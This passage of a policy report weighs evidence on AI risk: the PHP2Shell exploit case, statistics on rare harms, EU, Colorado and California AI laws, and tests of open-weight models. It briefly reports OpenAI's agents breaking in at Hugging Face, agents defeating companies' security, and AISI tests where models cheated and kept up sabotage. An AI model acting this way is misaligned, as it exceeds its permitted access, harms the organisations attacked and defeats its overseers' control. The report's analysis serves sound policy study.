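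Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had left unpatched and deliberately made easy to break into. However, another security firm withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and had entered a network linked to the US government. By the end of the month, there had been some real break-ins but no wave of mass hacking.

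The patches may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit for one to happen. The attack figures are consistent with both explanations. The German officials found the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected, which gives some support to the second. But the security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works on ordinary server configurations, which suggests that the criminals might have succeeded with more time. Anyone who counts PHP2Shell as another false alarm is assuming that the precautions made no difference.

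The case is better evidence about what AI does for experts. A new team, working with AI, turned bugs that people had dismissed for two years into working attacks, although the team's own skill was partly responsible. The case doesn't show how much AI helped the attackers. The same abilities also helped the defenders, who learned of the flaws in time to prepare a patch.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

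Observation is very good at revealing harms that are common and easy to recognise. Bing Chat's threats came to light within days, and students' cheating within months. Observation is much worse at ruling out a rare disaster because, as in tests, a harm that never appears in n independent uses could still have a rate of about 3/n.

The figure comes from a short calculation. If an event has probability p in each of n trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a record of no events:

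(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The statistical rule of three implies that a harm affecting one user in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of affecting at least one of the first 3,000 users. A popular model reaches that many people almost immediately, so anyone looking for the harm should find it soon.

For a catastrophe, the natural unit is a year, because what matters is how likely society is to suffer one in a given period. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so there have been about four years of widespread use. When n is that small the approximation is poor, but the exact formula gives:

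p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent, by this standard, with an annual risk as high as 53 per cent. There are good reasons to think the risk is lower, but they come from other evidence. The biosecurity specialists surveyed in 2025, for example, put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match top virologists. Four years without such an epidemic would have a 99 per cent chance of occurring at the lower risk and a 94 per cent chance at the higher one, so they barely help distinguish the two. Showing from experience alone that the annual risk is no more than 0.3 per cent would take about 1,000 years without an epidemic.

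People use AI billions of times a week, and a sample that large can reveal faults that affect users separately, such as bad medical advice. But conversations with one model are not independent trials of a fault that all its copies share. If a rare condition would make every copy fail at once, a billion conversations without that condition provide almost no evidence about what would happen under it.

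Under-reporting raises this limit further. If people notice and report only a share d of failures, the highest failure rate consistent with no reports in n independent uses is about 3/(dn). For a million uses, that is 3 in a million if every failure is reported and 30 in a million if only one in ten is.

Officials detected the rare nerve disease during the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme because doctors reported cases and the government could compare vaccinated people with everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar system of adverse event reporting for AI, and argue that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it uncovers without new powers over AI. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. To work as well as the vaccine reports did, AI reporting would also need figures on how many people use each model and for what, which only the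 developers now have.

Observation would be more useful if it included near misses, which are more frequent than disasters and happen earlier. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning of this kind, and it came from a company that could still change its agents and their test conditions. Officials in 1976 could likewise stop giving the swine flu vaccine once they saw the side effect.

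## The record of AI laws so far

Governments have tried both regulating AI first and studying it first. The European Union and Colorado wrote detailed rules early and then postponed them, while California's governor vetoed a strict bill, commissioned a study and signed a lighter law a year later. Comparing these places is a rough natural experiment, though nobody assigned the laws at random. The different choices may still have had different results.

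### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many that help employers, banks, schools and the police make decisions about people. The high-risk rules are general, so companies rely on technical standards to learn how to comply.

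The standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says these delays made the burden on companies "heavier than expected" but doesn't estimate that burden in euros. National Law Review reports that most high-risk duties were delayed by sixteen months, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a one-year delay for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

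| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in employment, education, credit, policing and similar areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or two years later for models already on sale | Unchanged |
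| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared for the original deadline had therefore spent money earlier than they needed to, and companies that had waited in the hope of a delay had avoided doing so.

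This supports part of the case for studying first, because legislators fixed a date before anyone had worked out how companies could show they complied. But more research on AI's harms would not have supplied the missing knowledge, which was mostly about compliance. The standards bodies were also writing to fit the Act, so passing it later would probably have delayed the standards too.

The EU also conceded that its original definition of a "safety component" risked treating AI as high-risk when the danger did not justify it. The amendment therefore excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar objection to laws that label whole fields high-risk.

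The same amendment tightened the law where harm had appeared. It added the ban on sexual images after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the ban began on 2 December.

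The EU revised a major law, the AI Act, less than two years after it came into force, which counts against the claim that bad rules last. This is weak evidence, though, because the EU postponed the rules before engineers had built many products around them.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Companies would have had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year.

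Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. In 2025 they could not agree on changes, so they only postponed it to the end of June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law until he had written detailed rules and the court had ruled on the challenge.

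Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as lighter. The new law drops the risk programmes and impact assessments. From January 2027, developers must describe their systems' intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations to the businesses that use them. A business must tell people when it uses such a system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human to review the decision.

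Legislators had been stuck for two years, but the replacement became law thirteen days after its introduction. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A working group of legislators and officials had done preparatory work, and the court case had given everyone a reason to reach an agreement.

Colorado's AI law produced some evidence even though it never took effect. In 2024 the state's budget analysts assumed that the law would not apply to any existing government computer system. Software suppliers then added generative AI to ordinary products, and the state's technology office began to list these systems and evaluate their risks to comply with the law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) adds that agencies disagreed about which systems the law covered.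 The Judicial Department thought it covered software that gives risk scores to people on probation, and asked for seven full-time staff to deal with it but received funding for half a post.

The gap between seven posts and half a post shows how uncertain the cost of a vaguely worded duty can be. The replacement law is much cheaper to start. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) puts the state's cost at $56,286, nearly all of it for a lawyer's time to write the detailed rules. Neither figure includes what private companies spent preparing for the 2024 law.

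Nobody had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's 2024 law, so its repeal provides no evidence about whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination. But the state's experience complicates the argument for process rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell expect such rules to be much less burdensome than substantive ones, yet an annual impact assessment is a process rule, and so are many of the EU's high-risk duties. Legislators in both places decided that these rules were too burdensome or too early. Both laws applied to ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI developers, and many of those employers and lenders had no staff who could do the work.

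### California from veto to study to law

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter than any AI law California has passed since. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that it would have limited the deployment of dangerous models, required audits and created a new regulatory board. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to shut their models down.

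In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for a study, which became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues (June 2025).

Three weeks later, Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report's advice (announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in 2026. Gathering evidence first therefore put about a year between the veto and a signed law, which is a short delay for major legislation.

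SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

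The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet this threshold. A fine can be at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Complying probably costs them little too, since several had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's narrow scope applies equally to SB 53, the law he signed. The legislature acknowledged the problem in the bill's text, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be necessary (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

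Legislators also removed some of the provisions that would have produced the most reliable evidence. In July 2025 the bill required an outside auditor to check annually whether each developer followed its own safety plan, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law omitted this requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects when they report dangers.

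### What SB 53 has revealed

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies choose their own precautions, requires them to disclose their reasons, and gives officials information to check them. The report discloses that two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

The law has given officials more information than it has given the public. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If the five to eight companies all followed the three-month schedule, officials would receive 20 to 32 summaries a year. The summaries are useful because developers often use a model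 internally before anyone outside can examine it. But the public cannot read them, and California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law.

The state will publish its first summary of the incident reports in 2027, with the data anonymized and aggregated. With so few companies, even a little detail might identify the developer, so officials may have to leave out the information other developers need most.

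SB 53 also did not cover the most important incident of its first year, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. The statute counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which excludes near misses like this one and probably explains the gap. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

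By September 2026 Newsom wanted stronger rules. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The state published the resulting recommendations in November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them.

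| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in effect since 2026 | State recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a safety plan | Developer writes and publishes a framework | State sets minimum standards |
| Independent checks | Compulsory audits | None | Testing during training, development and use |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty | State can also order a shutdown in an emergency |
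| Substantive limits | Limits on deploying dangerous models | None | State can cap AI that designs its own successor without human input |

Twenty-six months after the veto of SB 1047, California produced recommendations that are in some respects stricter than the bill. Alondra Nelson, one of the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based policy in 2024, was among the experts who advised on them.

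Supporters of early action can fairly say that California lost two years. But the veto was not necessarily a mistake given what Newsom knew in 2024, and SB 1047 might not have stopped the break-in, because an annual audit can easily miss a weak test environment. The evidence that changed his mind came mainly from incidents and companies' own disclosures. California would have had most of that evidence without SB 53, so the case for evidence-seeking laws can't rest on what the law has revealed so far.

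### Washington, the other states and Britain

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois resemble California's SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their similarity is weak evidence that the design works because, according to Ziosi and her co-authors, SB 53 inspired the other two before it had produced results.

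Many more states have studied AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 had set up committees to do so, and 18 of those committees had published a report. The reports discussed benefits more than risks, and often treated the risks briefly and vaguely, so appointing a committee does not guarantee useful evidence. It does not have to delay legislation either. Earlier research cited in the paper found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

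The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, as when it requested the staged release of GPT-5.6. Such a request can produce evidence within weeks, faster than a statute could, but a company with a worrying model has more reason to refuse. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, he put in doubt a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their models and computing power.

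The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws. It proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI and threatened to withhold federal money from states that restricted the technology, but Congress rejected the plan, which was broader than the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different laws, since the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. A moratorium without a federal law in its place would have reduced that burden, but also prevented states from learning from one another.

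Britain still has no general AI statute. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues thought a draft might appear within months, but in November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose to seek international principles before a domestic bill. Even without a statute, Britain's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best public evidence about frontier models, including tests in which models cheated and continued acts of sabotage. A government can therefore learn a lot without a law if it pays for skilled staff and developers cooperate. The institute's work depends on that cooperation, and a statute would matter most if a developer stopped cooperating.

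### The fifteen objectives, updated

Casper and colleagues proposed fifteen objectives for laws that produce evidence, and in February 2025 they checked six countries and the EU against them. Under these objectives, governments would run AI institutes and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would document each model's purpose, risks, security, computing power, shutdown procedures and effects in use. Independent assessors would also examine the risks. The public and the courts would have access to the documents. Developers would label AI-generated content and report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

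The EU did best, with nine objectives met and five partly met. The United States and Britain had each met only one, by setting up an institute. No country let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The next table updates the main rows and leaves out rules that were still only proposals in February 2025.

| Objective | Met in February 2025 | Main change by December 2026 |
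|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | California requires summaries of risks from internal use |
| Independent risk assessments | None in full; China, EU and South Korea in part | California will certify assessors; a general duty to use them is only a recommendation |
| Plans to reduce risks | EU; China and South Korea in part | California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks |
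| Shutdown procedures | EU in part | California officials recommend compulsory procedures |
| Access to documents | China, EU and South Korea in part | California requires published frameworks but keeps incident reports confidential |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU | California protects some employees |
| Incident reporting | EU | California, New York and Illinois require it |

California's SB 53 at least partly meets six objectives that the United States had not met, counting the basic information that developers must publish about their models. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but this state law matters more than most because, by Governor Newsom's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California.

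But the table records only the text of laws, so a tick does not mean that anyone has learned anything. The EU had nine ticks in February 2025, six months before its duties on general-purpose models began. California gets credit for incident reporting although its law did not cover the year's best-known incident. A better measure would be how many reports officials received, how many contained information new to them, and whether anyone changed a model or a safeguard as a result. No government has published figures like these for its AI law.

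Independent assessment is the largest remaining gap. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying organisations that can assess AI models. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them as "super-auditors", which would be able to judge whether a developer does more than the legal minimum. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors. California is building the capacity to audit before deciding whether to require audits, and might avoid the EU's mistake of setting a deadline before the means to comply existed.

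### If-then commitments in law

A complete if-then commitment specifies a danger, a test that would reveal it, the action that must follow and the person or body that judges the result. None of the laws described above requires a specific safeguard when a model has a particular dangerous ability. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close, since it gives developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power extra duties to test for serious risks and reduce them. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the Act leaves the choice of safeguards largely open.

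SB 53 works indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These frameworks typically contain if-then commitments. If a company promises to add extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a test of biological skills, and then doesn't add them, the attorney general can seek a fine. This is close to the law proposed in the *Transformer* article.

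The arrangement gives companies an incentive to be vague, because the attorney general can enforce a promise to respond in a precise way to a precise test result much more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Developers can also set their thresholds high or rewrite their frameworks. Ziosi and her co-authors count the required level of detail among the choices that California must make early, and it may determine whether these commitments constrain developers.

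The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's SB 53 gives officials no way to act against a company that releases an unreasonably dangerous model. ARI also argues that the law is hard to update. A state agency must recommend changes to its key definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. ARI thinks California can manage this because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It expects Congress to be much slower, so it thinks a federal law would need an agency with the power to set standards.

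When the European Commission first proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, it tied their start to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. This condition concerned whether companies were ready to comply, not how dangerous the systems were. Such a condition prevents a deadline from arriving before companies can comply, but it also lets anyone who delays the standards delay the law. The final regulation set fixed dates instead.

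California's proposed power to order a shutdown would be an if-then commitment only if the law stated what counts as an emergency. An official with wide discretion can respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but developers can't tell in advance what would trigger an order, and the official may face heavy pressure to do nothing. A law could name a few triggers and keep a general emergency power for everything else.

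Legislators have good reason to hesitate before making a particular test result a trigger in a statute, because the test may soon be out of date. They could instead put the duty to act in the statute and let an agency choose and replace the test. The statute could also set a deadline for choosing the first test, so that the agency can't study the question indefinitely.

### How little the comparison can prove

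The laws differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Colorado's 2024 law concerned discrimination in decisions about people, SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and the EU's AI Act covers both. If one worked better than another, the reason might be its subject, the size of the companies it covers or the competence of its officials, rather than whether evidence or rules came first. Lawmakers also did not always choose that order freely. Industry lobbying helped weaken SB 53, and a lawsuit helped end Colorado's first law, so neither outcome resulted solely from lawmakers learning more.

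The periods are also short and the numbers small. Suppose that frontier developers have an average of four serious incidents a year, that each is independent of the others, and that only one occurs in the year after a new law. The law might seem to have prevented three-quarters of them. But chance alone would produce a year with one incident or none about 9 per cent of the time:

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4) ≈ 0.09

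A law that requires developers to report incidents also changes how many are recorded. If developers used to keep half of their incidents secret and now report them all, the recorded number will double even if AI systems have become no more dangerous. To know whether its law works, a government has to measure incidents the same way before and after the law takes effect, and none of these governments arranged to do that.

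AI companies sell the same models almost everywhere. A developer that writes a safety framework for California publishes it to the whole world, and one that tests a model for the EU may release the tested version in every country. Following the strictest rule everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining different versions. Places with weak rules then get some of the benefit of strict rules elsewhere, so comparing the two will understate what the strict rules achieved. A badly designed rule in one large market can likewise burden users in all the others.

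More useful data should become available from 2027, when California publishes its first summary of incidents and Colorado's new duties take effect. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027 unless the EU postpones them again. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report every year on enforcement.

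## What has been measured about open-weight models

Developers cannot recall published weights, so evidence about an open-weight model is most useful before its release. Much of the early research on these models did not measure how much danger releasing the weights adds.

### How to show marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for showing that open-weight models increase a particular kind of misuse. A researcher should:

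1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources
2. establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models
3. describe society's existing defences
4. give evidence of the marginal risk, taking that existing risk and those defences into account
5. judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

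The marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools, depends on the harm. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was considerable for fake sexual images, and hard to defend against. People made such images with Photoshop long before open-weight image models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could train the open models to depict a specific person, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models.

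"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not establish that open-weight models add to it. Seven studies are a small sample, and some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the paper sets out its criteria, so anyone can repeat the check.

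Even a complete analysis using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the added risk against the added benefits and covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

Later work has filled in some of the steps. In biology, uplift trials now give evidence of marginal risk. The largest laboratory trial used closed models without their usual filters, so it is a reasonable guide to open-weight models of similar ability. For sexual images, the evidence of harm has strengthened. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

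The 2024 judgement about software flaws is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. The experiment is good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, which also depends on what attackers could do with a closed model or their own skill.

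Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has a commercial interest in open release, but this finding does not make companies like it look good.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually gain a new ability before open-weight models do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

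AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

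AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the true gap may be a little shorter.

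The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table compares these results with other estimates from 2026.

| Estimate | Open models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
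| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not establish whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in overall ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The organisations use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result.

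On some tests, the gap disappears. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking. A regulator worried about hacking should use the gap in hacking rather than a general ranking.

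A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research that the length of the hacking tasks AI can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks only about 43 to 61 per cent as long. AISI also warns that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large improvements seen in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

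### What a six-month gap allows

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, researchers can study it and the developer can still correct a mistake. AISI describes the gap before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. Governments can also use this time to learn about the next open-weight models before anyone publishes them, if testers can use the closed models without their filters.

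Suppose that a government first tests the closed model, then makes a rule, and then gives defenders time to repair their systems. If the gap is G months and the three stages take T, L and D months, the time left over is:

G − (T + L + D)

The durations below are assumptions. Testing takes half a month, roughly the minimum for an evaluation like METR's, and defence takes four months. A new statute takes a year, about the time between California's veto of SB 1047 and its signing of SB 53. Rewriting a bill already before the legislature takes three months, about as long as California needed after its experts reported. In the last row, a trial on people replaces the quick test. It takes eight months, the time between the start of the big laboratory trial and the publication of its results.

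| Plan | Months needed | Left from a 4-month gap | Left from a 6-month gap | Left from an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then pass a new statute | 0.5 + 12 + 4 = 16.5 | −12.5 | −10.5 | −8.5 |
| Test, then rewrite a current bill | 0.5 + 3 + 4 = 7.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Test under a rule already in force | 0.5 + 0 + 4 = 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Run a trial on people under a rule already in force | 8 + 0 + 4 = 12 | −8 | −6 | −4 |

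With a six-month gap, only a quick test under an existing rule leaves time to spare. This is a strong practical argument for if-then commitments, but the margin is small, and a four-month gap would eliminate it.

The stages can overlap. Defenders can start work as soon as the tests are finished, so rewriting a current bill need not delay them. Testers can also start before the closed model's public release, and each month of early access adds a month to the total. But a rule that restricts publication has to be in force before the weights are released, and it has to cover the developer. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so an American or European law might not apply to the developer.

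### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

People can remove the safeguards from published weights, so testing a model as released does not show how dangerous it could become. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure the worst case by training versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and to answer every request (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

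OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss extra training and compared it with its closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both biology and hacking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any simulated network attacks without hints.

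To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues also tested three existing open-weight models. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but usually by a small margin. On most tests, at least one of the existing models did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

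OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Rival models would probably have improved too, so the comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss added. The study may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the training material was limited, the software tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up.

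The study is still much more informative than a count of how often the released model refuses harmful requests. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A safeguard should last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material, so developers can try filtering the training data, for example by removing documents about biological threats. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) significantly reduced what models knew about such threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

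Filtering also seems to last longer than removing the knowledge after training. Research cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing later removal. Tse and colleagues report that filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues doubt that any current method creates a meaningful barrier, because even much more retraining may be cheap.

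OpenAI had less success with filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. A model can still learn a great deal from half of a large body of text, so this result is stronger evidence against halving the data than against filtering it thoroughly.

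Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It may be a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need closely related knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about a dangerous topic can still use a textbook or paper that someone gives it, so an open-weight model with a search tool may recover part of what the filter removed.

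The effect of filtering a model's training data is also hard to measure. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of some viruses. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes, but nobody knows how well it would have done if the data had never been filtered. To find out, a developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is expensive for frontier models.

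*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The paper found that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch. A company could therefore publish the filtered weights and keep the full model's weights closed, while still letting biologists with a good reason use the full model.

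### Measured benefits

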